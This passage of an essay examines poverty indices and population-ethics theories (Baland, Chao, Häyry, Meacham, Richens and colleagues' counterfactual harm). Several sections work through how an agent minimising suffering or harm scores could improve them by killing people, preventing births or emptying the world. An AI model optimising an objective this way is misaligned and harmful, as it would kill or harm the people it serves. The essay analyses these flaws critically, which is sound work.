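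### Old-age poverty in eleven countries

Lefèbvre and colleagues applied both treatments of the dead to people aged 60 and over in eleven European countries in 2007. They first estimated how many people were missing from each income group by calculating how many would be alive if the group had the life expectancy of the richest group of the same sex and country. A 60-year-old man in Estonia's lowest income group could expect to live another 11.7 years, compared with 21.6 in the highest. Every 100 surviving men in the lowest group therefore count as 185.

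They then assigned the missing people either their past income or an income so low that living longer on it would be no better than death. They calculated this low income partly from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. It came to between 53 and 626 euros a year, depending on the country, so under this second method every missing person counted as poor, including those who had been rich.

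The table shows the headcount ratio under each treatment, in percent.

| | Living people only | Past income | Income equivalent to death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 24.5 | 26.2 | 38.5 |
| Portugal | 24.9 | 25.5 | 27.8 |
| Czech Republic | 5.5 | 5.7 | 19.0 |
| Sweden | 10.2 | 10.4 | 14.3 |
| Men in Estonia | 15.8 | 19.3 | 40.1 |
| Women in Estonia | 29.2 | 31.0 | 37.4 |

Estonia has slightly less old-age poverty than Portugal if we count only the living, and slightly more if we also count people who died early, using their past incomes. Under the harsher treatment, the gap between the sexes in Estonia also reverses, because poor men there die much earlier.

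The exact figures depend on strong assumptions. No European country had published life expectancy by income, so Lefèbvre and colleagues estimated it from life expectancy by education, assuming that the two rankings are similar. The last column also depends heavily on treating death as extreme poverty. The middle column is the better guide to how much early deaths hide ordinary poverty, and its changes are modest.

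However, assigning the dead their past incomes does not always make the index neutral to deaths. Lefèbvre and colleagues prove that neutrality generally requires assigning each dead person the income she would have had if she had survived. Suppose that half of a country's poor young people would have escaped poverty by age 60. If those who die keep their youthful incomes, all of them count as poor in old age, so a higher death rate makes the index worse. Deaths among people who were comfortable when young improve the index if many of them would have become poor.

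### Counting early death as a deprivation

Baland and colleagues think the income that someone who died early might have earned is irrelevant, because dying young is itself a deprivation. They would give two countries the same score if both had the same number of poor people and the same number of early deaths, even if only one country's dead would have been poor had they lived.

Baland and colleagues show that a simple way to apply this idea, averaging the poverty rate and the rate of early death, gives inconsistent results. In their example, two people are born each year, nobody lives longer than two years, and dying before then counts as early. The two newborns are never poor. In society A, both one-year-olds are alive and poor. In society B, one of them is dead, and in society C both are.

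| Society | Poverty rate among the living | Share who have died early | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

If an index averages the poverty rate and the death rate, one poor person's death can make it worse and a second poor person's death can make it better. This happens because the poverty rate is a share of the living, while the death rate is a share of everyone, living or dead. The Human Poverty Index, an established measure that combines poverty with the chance of dying early, has the same fault.

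Their own measure, Inherited Deprivation, divides both by the same number:

ID = (p + γd) / (f + p + d)

Here p is the number of living people who are poor, f is the number of living people who are not poor, and d is the number of people who died early and would still be below a chosen age threshold today. γ is the weight given to a year lost to early death relative to a year spent in poverty.

The next table applies the headcount version of each approach to the ten people in the original example, assuming they are all below the age threshold.

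| | Nobody dies | One poor person dies | All four poor people die | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living people only | 4/10 | 3/9 | 0/6 | 0/0 |
| Fixed denominator of ten | 4/10 | 3/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| The dead keep their past incomes | 4/10 | 4/10 | 4/10 | 4/10 |
| Inherited Deprivation, γ = 1 | 4/10 | 4/10 | 4/10 | 10/10 |
| Inherited Deprivation, γ = 2 | 4/10 | 5/10 | 8/10 | 20/10 |

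With γ = 1, killing the four poor people no longer improves the score. It stays at 4/10, so the objective is indifferent between killing them and leaving them in poverty. Killing the other six worsens the score, but killing the poor does so only if γ is above 1. With γ = 0.5, killing all four poor people would improve the score to 2/10, so the paradox would return.

Much of the moral argument is therefore about the weight γ. Baland and colleagues argue that it should be at least 1, because with a lower weight, a policy whose only effect was to let a poor person live one year longer would increase total deprivation. They also argue that poor people could end their lives and very few do, which suggests that they prefer poverty to death. This argument is weaker, since people can stay alive out of fear, religious conviction or duty to their families even when their lives are bad. But it gives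 some support to the claim that living another year in poverty is usually better than dying.

In 2015, people in the developing world spent 705 million person-years in poverty, and early deaths that year removed another 402 million person-years, using an age threshold of 50. If a year lost to early death has the same weight as a year in poverty (γ = 1), leaving out early death misses about 36 percent of total deprivation. A higher weight would increase that share. In 8 percent of the countries and periods that Baland and colleagues studied, income poverty and total deprivation moved in opposite directions.

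In further work on a poverty-adjusted measure of life expectancy, Baland, Cassan and Decerf looked at cases in which mortality and poverty led to different conclusions. They could rank about a third of these cases by assuming only that being poor is no worse than being dead. Ranking the rest requires a more exact judgement about how bad death is compared with poverty.

### Where the protection runs out

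Inherited Deprivation doesn't count people who die after reaching the age threshold. Baland and colleagues reason that everyone dies eventually, so only an early death is a deprivation. But with a threshold of 50 and four poor people in a population of ten, the death of a poor 60-year-old lowers the score from 4/10 to 3/9. The mortality paradox therefore remains for poor people above the threshold. Raising the threshold to 80 would remove the paradox for most of them, but it would also treat a death at 79 as premature.

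The penalty also expires. A person who dies at 20 counts as missing for only about thirty years, because after that she would have passed the threshold anyway. If everyone died today, the score with γ = 1 would stay at its worst for about fifty years, until the youngest victim would have turned 50. After that, nobody would be alive or counted as prematurely dead, and the index would be 0/0 again.

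Suppose an agent adds up the index over time, does not discount the future, and gives the empty years a score of zero. Killing everyone adds about 50 points to the total, one for each of those fifty years. Leaving the population as it is adds 0.4 a year, which reaches 50 after 125 years and then keeps growing. A population with persistent poverty would therefore have a worse total than the empty world if it lasted long enough.

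Baland and colleagues offer a second index, Generated Deprivation, which assigns all the lost years to the year of death. They developed it because the first index, Inherited Deprivation, responds slowly. Haiti's 2010 earthquake produces a single sharp peak in Generated Deprivation but keeps Inherited Deprivation raised for years. The faster index is more useful to a government judging its current policies. In an emptied world, however, Generated Deprivation becomes 0/0 the next year, since there are no living people and no new deaths.

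### Why these repairs leave out people who are never born

All of these repairs keep a list of people who have lived, and we can work out how many years each person lost from her date of birth. This doesn't work for people who are never born, because they have no dates of birth and there is no definite number of them. To count them as missing, we would have to decide how many births there should have been. That number is the target population of the previous section, and it doesn't measure anyone's deprivation.

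Suppose the ten people escape poverty, have no children and live comfortably into old age. No one dies early or goes without anything. Inherited Deprivation is zero while any of them is alive and 0/0 once they have all died, so it does not penalise a world that empties through childlessness.

Dividing by population gives some reason to have children while poverty remains, because non-poor children lower the share of poor people. That reason weakens as poverty falls and disappears once the share is zero, since 0/11 is no better than 0/10. At that point, if each child has a small risk of poverty or early death, having no children gives a slightly better expected score for as long as anyone is alive.

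### Chao's average of frustrated preferences

The philosopher Roger Chao's *Negative Average Preference Utilitarianism* (2012) combines two of these ideas in a moral theory. Chao accepts that minimising total suffering would require destroying the world, and that minimising average suffering would require killing those who suffer most. He therefore counts frustrated preferences instead, as Fehige does, so even a painless killing does some harm.

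Unlike Fehige, he averages the frustrations, because adding them up would rule out almost every birth. Parents may then have a child if they expect its level of frustration to be below the average. He believes this theory avoids the repugnant conclusion and has no counterintuitive implications.

Chao's argument against killing works only if the average includes the dead. Suppose four people have lifetime frustrations of 10, 20, 30 and 40, for an average of 25. If we average only over the living, killing the fourth lowers the average to 20, however much she wanted to live. So Chao, like the economists, has to count the frustrations of the dead along with those of the living.

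Even with that repair, the fourth person is protected only if her wish to live outweighs the frustration ahead of her, as under a simple sum. If 25 of her 40 units lie in the future and her wish to live is worth only 15, killing her lowers her total to 30 and the average to 22.5.

Chao expects the wish to live to be strong enough, because people who preferred death would probably have killed themselves. Baland and colleagues argue similarly about poverty, but Chao's argument faces a further difficulty. A person may choose to keep living for good things she expects to come to want and enjoy, but Chao's theory gives satisfied preferences no weight of their own. The person's choice is therefore good evidence that she prefers her future to death, but not that dying would leave her with more frustration than living.

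His rule about children works fairly well for an average family in an average world, although it narrowly rules out a child who is expected to be exactly average. It works badly at the extremes. If everyone's frustration is 1,000, the rule allows a child whose frustration will be 900, although her life may be dreadful. If everyone's frustration is 0.1, it forbids a child whose frustration will be 0.2, although her life may be wonderful. The population of that second world would have to die out if no couple could expect a child to be as fortunate as themselves.

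A version of Hurka's objection appears in Chao's article, with a single paper cut in place of the toothache. Chao replies that the objection depends on imagining somebody who judges existence without existing, which is impossible. He writes that we feel a loss when we picture an empty world only because we are here to picture it. But the people making the comparison exist, and they can rank outcomes that don't include them, as people do when they make a will. Chao himself compares a child's existence with her non-existence when he decides whether her parents may have her.

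He could give a better answer from his own formula. A world that never had any inhabitants has an average of 0/0, so his theory ranks it neither above nor below the world with the paper cut. He would need a further principle to say that the paper cut is worth it.

Chao also writes that his theory concerns only people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. That excludes a child whose birth depends on her parents' decision, so it is unclear why her expected frustration should determine whether they may have her.

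## Counting only harm to particular people

Other philosophers besides Chao have wanted to limit whose interests count. They hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for some particular person. An objective based on this view is called person-affecting. It seems to penalise killing everyone, since that would usually be very bad for the people who die. But a population that stops having children may harm no one, because nobody is worse off for never having been born.

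### Häyry's five questions

In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) sets out a negative utilitarianism meant to avoid a duty to end all life. Like other strict versions, it gives no weight to happiness. It counts the frustration of two fundamental needs, not to suffer and to rule oneself. Häyry holds that thwarting someone's autonomy is as bad as making her suffer, and bad independently of any suffering it causes.

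His procedure takes a person or group and something that might frustrate their needs, such as an illness, a law or their own continued existence. It then asks:

1. Does this thing increase or prolong the frustration of their fundamental needs? If not, nobody has a duty.
2. Are they autonomous? If not, skip to question 4.
3. Do they accept it? If so, nobody has a duty.
4. Can they avoid or remove it without involving others? If so, nobody has a duty. If not, others have a provisional duty to do it for them.
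5. Would its absence frustrate the fundamental needs of other people? If not, the duty stands. If so, the theory defers the case to a wider ethical inquiry.

Häyry defers these conflicts to a wider inquiry because he thinks measuring suffering against autonomy is "patently unfeasible". That inquiry draws on logic, common sense and proportionality, and he leaves its details open.

He applies the procedure to a Big Red Button that would make humankind vanish instantly. Continued existence prolongs people's frustration, but humanity can accept this, so the procedure stops at question 3 and nobody has a duty to press the button. He holds that people who disagree may end their own lives but not anyone else's. For the same reason, an individual who wants to go on living has a provisional right to do so.

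Having children is different, because a child would have needs of its own that could be frustrated. Häyry argues that if parents had a right to reproduce, some individuals who don't yet exist would have a duty to be born. He calls the parents' claim "bold, approaching bizarre". Refusing it would frustrate the parents' autonomy, so the theory formally defers the case, but he thinks people have a strong provisional duty not to have children. If everyone freely agreed to stop having children, extinction would be rational but not a moral duty. Humanity could bring it about only through its own choices, and Häyry treats pursuing one's own interests as a matter of prudence, not moral duty.

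The theory therefore rules out killing people who want to live, but permits childlessness and even recommends it. Häyry doesn't discuss removing the capacity to suffer. His procedure would presumably forbid doing this to people against their will and allow it if they accepted it.

An empty world contains no frustration, so it remains the best outcome by his theory of value. People's power to refuse protects them, so those who can't refuse have weaker protection. Suppose a newborn orphan has a painful illness and nobody would miss her. Her continued life frustrates her need not to suffer, she is not autonomous, she can't help herself, and her death would frustrate no one else. Taken literally, the five questions imply a duty to end her life.

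Häyry would probably resist this conclusion. He avoids a similar one about wild animals by suggesting that their instincts may express an autonomous will to survive, and he thinks caution should stop us from making them extinct. But he denies such a will to embryos and fetuses on the ground that they are not self-sustaining and self-directing, and this reasoning partly applies to newborns, who are not very self-sustaining either.

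### Akerma's castaway

In *On Matti Häyry's “Exit Duty Generator”*, Akerma argues that the reform is unnecessary. Negative utilitarians can count mental suffering as well as physical pain, and he thinks thwarting someone's autonomy matters only if somebody notices. He imagines that he is suffering alone on an island and has written in his diary that he wants to go on living. Someone kills him instantly out of pity, and his family never finds out. Akerma holds that this doesn't harm him, since it doesn't make him worse off.

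Akerma extends the argument to a scientist who alters a particle collider so that a black hole swallows the Earth in a thousandth of a second. Nobody has time to notice, and nobody is left whose preferences could be frustrated. He accepts that killing one person in a robbery would then be more reprehensible than abolishing the human race at once, a result he calls "grotesquely counterintuitive". He adds that he would not press the button, because it might not work and because he could not overcome his drive for self-preservation.

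This argument denies Häyry's premise that autonomy matters independently of suffering more than it refutes him. Häyry's third question is also about what people accept while they are alive, and they can refuse before anyone presses the button. The claim that the castaway is no worse off depends on what we compare. If we compare his condition before and after death, nobody is left to be worse off. But if we compare the life he had with the longer one he would otherwise have had, he may have lost a great deal.

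Akerma's comments on procreation are more persuasive. He points out that nobody can have a duty to be born, because before a child exists there is no one to have the duty. He prefers to say that anyone who comes into existence will inevitably suffer, and that we can't justify this. Even if a couple suffer terribly from being childless and their child would suffer very little, he advises against having the child, because the suffering of its descendants would eventually exceed the couple's. But he opposes forcing people to remain childless, since this would cause them immense suffering.

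For wild animals, however, Akerma favours complete and painless sterilisation where it is ecologically safe. This would empty the world of animals without killing any of them, but Häyry's caution about interfering with other species seems to rule it out.

### Harm as a shortfall from a default

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the common account of harm, which asks whether someone would have been better off without the act, into a formula that a machine could use:

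harm = expected value of max(0, U_default − U_actual)

U_actual is the person's utility after the agent's action, and U_default is the utility she would have had if the agent had taken a specified default action. Because of the maximum, the harm is zero if the agent's action leaves her better off than the default would have. The agent can't observe what would have happened under the default, so it needs a causal model to estimate U_default.

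Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Both have a recovery rate of 80 percent but differ in harm. The first kills nobody, but half of the patients killed by the second would have recovered without it. Compared with no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second.

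Richens and colleagues propose that an agent should maximise U − λh, where U is utility, h is harm and λ is the extra weight the agent gives to harm. In a model of a drug for schizophrenia, they found that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 percent and the benefit by only 2 percent.

Another example from the paper resembles the empty-world problem. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, though it could be much higher or lower. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return the $80, or make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that penalises variation in her return never chooses the free $10, and with a large enough penalty it cancels the investment. An assistant that penalises only harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never reduces her expected return. The first assistant's objective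 penalises variation even though the market causes it. Similarly, a penalty-only objective counts all suffering, whatever its cause, so an agent can improve its score by removing the people who suffer.

### One person alive and one not yet created

Suppose an agent's score is minus the harm it does to a person, A, compared with the default of leaving her alone. The rest of A's life is worth 10, after subtracting 3 for suffering. Killing her reduces that value to 0, a shortfall of 10, so it scores −10. Leaving her alone scores 0.

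The formula also gives sensible results when the agent removes A's capacity to suffer. If the agent makes her permanently unconscious, she loses 10 units, the same as if she had died. If it removes only her capacity for pain, her remaining life is worth 13 and there is no shortfall.

B doesn't exist yet. Her life would also be worth 10 and include 3 units of suffering. If the agent doesn't create her, nobody falls short of anything. If it does create her, she is no worse off, like the child in D'Alessandro's argument. As Johansson notes in *The Subject of Harm in Non-Identity Cases* (2018), this seems to hold on a simple counterfactual account even if the agent could have created someone much happier instead. Creating B and not creating her therefore both score 0.

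Some philosophers think that causing pain is a harm whatever would have happened otherwise. On Elizabeth Harman's account, which Richens and colleagues discuss, causing pain, disease, disability or death is a harm. If B's 3 units of suffering count as harm in this sense, creating her scores −3, so not creating her is better.

| Choice | Penalise all suffering | Penalise shortfalls | Penalise A's shortfall and B's suffering |
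|---|---|---|---|
| Kill A | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Leave A alone | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Create B | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Do not create B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unruh defends an account of harm that counts both losing well-being and being badly off. This account comes close to the last column if an episode of pain in a good life counts as being badly off. Richens and colleagues object to accounts that count only intrinsically bad states as harms. If someone steals half of a lottery winner's prize, the winner is harmed, although having half a jackpot is not a bad state to be in.

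Penalising only shortfalls makes doing nothing a new, unwanted optimum. The default action always scores 0, and no other action can score higher. If A falls ill and the agent could easily cure her, it scores 0 whether it cures her or ignores her.

The full objective, U − λh, avoids this because U rewards the cure. But if U counts only suffering, killing A changes the score from −3 to −10λ, so the objective protects her only if λ is above 0.3. For someone whose remaining life is worth 1 and includes 20 units of suffering, λ must be above 20. If the rest of a person's life has negative value, killing them counts as no harm, and no value of λ protects them. Richens and colleagues would reduce this problem by basing utility on the person's own preferences, so that someone who wanted to live would still lose something by dying.

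### Meacham's harm minimisation

Meacham (2012), in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, measures harm to each person from the best outcome available to them, which he calls their peak, instead of from a default. The harm in an outcome is the total amount by which the people in it fall below their peaks, and an option is permissible only if no other option does less harm.

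Suppose two people can have welfare of 10 each, or the first can have 15 and the second 0. The first person's peak is 15 and the second's is 10. The equal outcome leaves the first person 5 below her peak, while the unequal one leaves the second person 10 below his, so we should choose the equal outcome. Curing A would raise her to her peak, so ignoring her illness now counts as a harm, and doing nothing is no longer automatically best.

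When Meacham works out a person's peak welfare, he counts not existing as 0. Suppose we can create either nobody or two people, one with welfare 5 and the other with −5. If we create them, the happy person is at her peak and the unhappy one is 5 below his. Creating nobody does no harm, so it is the only permissible choice. This would be true even if the happy person's welfare were 5,000.

Meacham must also handle choices that affect which people exist. In a case from Parfit, a 14-year-old girl can have a child now, with a welfare of 5, or wait and have a different child with a welfare of 10. Neither child could have had a better life, so neither falls below their peak, yet having the child now seems wrong. Meacham therefore pairs people across outcomes. Anyone who exists before the choice is paired with herself. He then pairs as many of the others as possible, one to one, and uses the pairing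 that gives each outcome the least harm. The two children now count as the same person, whose peak is 10, so having the child early does 5 units of harm.

The pairing also avoids the repugnant conclusion. Suppose we can create either ten people at 100 or an enormous population at 1. Creating the larger population counts as harming ten of its members by 99 units each, for a total harm of 990, while creating the smaller one harms no one.

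But the pairing gives people with good lives a complaint about how we distributed welfare among them, and this can make the empty world the best outcome even when nobody would suffer. Suppose we can create nobody, two people with welfare levels of 5 and 10, or the same two people at 6 and 9. Whichever way we create them, one person has 1 unit less welfare than she could have had. Since that counts as harm and creating nobody does none, we are obliged to create nobody.

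Meacham accepts this result. He thinks we resist it because either pair would be permissible if the only alternative were creating nobody, and we wrongly assume that adding a third option can't change this. His counterexample is that creating someone at 5 is permissible if the only alternative is creating nobody, but wrong if we could instead create the same person at 10.

That comparison only partly supports him. The person at 5 has missed out on something we could have given her without making anyone worse off. In the case with two people, one can gain a unit only if the other loses one, and both have good lives either way. It is hard to see why their conflict over one unit should count in favour of creating neither. Most large decisions about the future involve conflicts like this, because different policies benefit different groups. If having no children were also an option and left existing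 people no worse off, it would often be the only option that gave no one a complaint.

### Whose complaints count

Person-affecting objectives differ in whose complaints they count. The next table gives the total complaint about four choices, treating not existing as a welfare of 0. We compare each choice with a single alternative, in which the complaint would not arise.

| Choice | People alive now | People who exist whatever we choose | People who exist in the chosen outcome | Everyone possible |
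|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a woman whose future is worth 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Leave pollution that will cost a future child 6, if the child will be born anyway | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Create a child at −5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Decline to create a child at 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Counting only people alive now protects them from killing, but it ignores pollution that would harm the next generation. Counting everyone who will exist whatever we choose fixes this for the child in the table. But if one of our options is for nobody to have children, no unborn child will exist under every option, so the complaint of 6 is no longer counted. Neither rule counts a child's misery as a reason against creating that child.

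Meacham counts everyone who exists in the chosen outcome, including people who have died. Killing someone therefore doesn't remove her complaint, just as killing a poor person doesn't remove her from a poverty index that still counts the dead. His rule also counts against creating the miserable child.

Only the last rule objects to leaving a happy child uncreated. It adds up how far every possible person falls below her peak:

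total complaint = Σ(peak_i − u_i)

The available options fix the peaks, so minimising the total complaint is the same as maximising the sum of welfare, Σu_i. Without pairing people across outcomes, this rule ranks outcomes by total welfare and so leads to the repugnant conclusion again.

It also allows killing people to replace them. Suppose we can leave the woman alive, or kill her and create someone at 12. If she lives, the person we didn't create has a complaint of 12, which is larger than the complaint of 10 she has if we kill her. The other three rules forbid the killing because they don't count complaints from people who never exist.

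### How childlessness can end a population without a complaint

If four people live out comfortable lives, miss nothing and have no children, the world ends up empty and no one has a complaint under the first three rules in the table. If their children would also have been perfectly content, continuing the population would tie with ending it.

The procreation asymmetry can break that tie in favour of ending it. If the only options are to have certain children or not to have them, Meacham's rule gives each child a score of min(0, u), where u is the child's lifetime welfare. A happy child scores 0 and a miserable one less. An objective that uses this rule is therefore penalty-only for new people, even if it values existing people's happiness, so no group of children can score higher than no children.

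For example, suppose that 990 of 1,000 future children would have a welfare of 50 and the other ten would have a welfare of −5. Their total welfare would be 49,450, but their score would be −50. Adding another million happy children would leave the score unchanged.

The asymmetry has this effect only if there is no reason at all to create happy lives. If the welfare of the 990 happy children counted at one hundredth of its full value, it would add 495 and the total would be 445. So someone who thinks there is "little" reason to create happy people may reach the opposite conclusion about extinction from someone who thinks there is none.

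Existing people's interests could also count in favour of having children. The last generation might be lonely, or lack carers in old age. If childlessness harmed each of the four people by 2 units, the total complaint against it would be 8. That would still be less than the 50 units of harm to the ten unhappy children.

Under Meacham's rule, this gradual ending is better than a massacre. If each of the four has a future worth 10, killing them does 40 units of harm. But suppose they can't be persuaded to remain childless, and the only alternative to killing them is for the 1,000 children to be born. That alternative would do 50 units of harm, so the rule would require killing the four. The rule requires killing whenever every other option does more harm.

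The philosophers Richard Sikora and Nils Holtug have argued that anyone who accepts the asymmetry must want humanity to stop reproducing. Meacham offers three replies.

Meacham argues that extinction is a poor test case, because our reactions to it also involve the right to have children, the wishes of people now alive and the value of the species. He suggests a cleaner example, in which a deity can create a world full of happy people and can add two more people, one extremely well off and one whose life is barely not worth living. The asymmetry implies that the deity should leave both out, and Meacham doesn't find this counterintuitive. The example is fair, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that the extremely happy life would be a great good. It also leaves a populated world either way, so it doesn't test the empty world that troubled many critics.

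Meacham also points out that having a child and not having one both change many other people's lives, so a couple has no reason to think that having a child will lead to more harm overall. This argument is much like Unruh's reply to the paralysis argument, and it works well for one couple. It doesn't work for everyone at once, because if nobody has children, there are eventually no other lives to change.

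His last reply is that we could measure harm by each person's expected welfare. Before the 1,000 children are born, each has a one in a hundred chance of being miserable and an expected welfare of 49.45. Since no child's expected welfare is below 0, having them does no harm, and continuing the population ties with ending it. A tie is an improvement, but it gives nobody a reason to continue. Measuring harm this way also means that the ten miserable lives we can confidently predict no longer count against having the children.

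A defender could also accept the conclusion, as would people who think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves.

### If everyone would die anyway

Meacham measures harm against the best available outcome, but Richens and colleagues have to choose a default to measure it against. In their example, if Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs as a present, she fails to benefit him but doesn't harm him, because the natural default is that he gets no present. If Alice works in a shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the natural default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him.

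Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility instead of a default action. For example, in European countries where people don't expect tips, they think it reasonable to set the default at the utility of not receiving one. They acknowledge that reasonable people can disagree about the default in a case of euthanasia, and so about whether there is harm. If we set A's default utility at 10, death puts her below it. If we set it at 0, death only brings her down to the default, so their definition does not count killing her as a harm.

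The choice matters most when someone is going to die anyway. Suppose that A's future is worth 10 if she survives, but a disease will kill her tomorrow unless the agent treats her. Ignoring the value of one more day, the scores are:

| What we compare with | Treat her | Do nothing | Kill her today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treating her | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Her best available outcome | 0 | −10 | −10 |
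| Doing nothing, but ignoring that killing her prevents death by disease | 0 | 0 | −10 |

If the default is doing nothing, killing A incurs no penalty. Neither does killing everybody if an asteroid is certain to destroy the Earth tomorrow and nobody can stop it. Meacham's rule also assigns no penalty in the asteroid case, because no available outcome would let anyone live longer.

The problem remains when the asteroid might miss. Suppose the forecast gives it a 10 percent chance of missing, and four people each have a future worth 10 if it does. The expected harm of killing them is then 4, compared with 40 if it were certain to miss. An objective that weighted harm and suffering equally would favour killing them if they would otherwise suffer more than 4 units in total while they waited, so how well it protects them depends on the forecast.

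The last row of the table shows how Richens and colleagues would deal with this. In their example, Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have robbed him. Bob would have lost his property anyway, so by the simple formula Alice does him no harm. They recommend ignoring Alice's effect on Eve. Eve didn't rob Bob, so we compare what happened with a case in which neither of them robs him and he keeps his property. The same method can count killing the four people as a loss of 40, even if an asteroid is on its way.

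However, Richens and colleagues do not recommend this method in every case. Suppose that Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice can't stop her but can shoot Bob painlessly first. The shooting is harmful if we ignore Alice's effect on Eve, but it spares Bob something worse if we include it. They think the second answer is the relevant one, although the causal structure is the same as in another of their cases, where a thief takes $1 from Bob and so prevents a second thief from taking $2. We therefore can't use the formula alone to decide which answer we want.

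Smart's ruler could claim to be like Alice with the gun, since he kills people to spare them future suffering. The formula clearly counts killing as a harm to people whose lives would be good, because they lose more than they avoid. If their future would be terrible, or they have only hours to live, the answer depends on which causes and effects the designer tells the agent to ignore.

Richens and colleagues don't offer a general method for choosing the default. They regard the freedom to choose it as a strength, and argue that questions about harm are ambiguous until we specify the comparison. They compare this with medical trials, in which researchers have to say what they are comparing a treatment with. That is a good defence for medicine, where doctors can often use standard care as the default, but there is no equally settled standard for the future of humanity.

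Making it the default that people continue to have children prevents a childless world from scoring 0 only if someone who never exists can fall short of the life she would have had. Under this default, B would have had a life worth 10, and not creating her would apparently be a loss to her of all 10. If someone who never exists can't fall short in this way, that loss doesn't count as a harm, and a childless world still scores 0.
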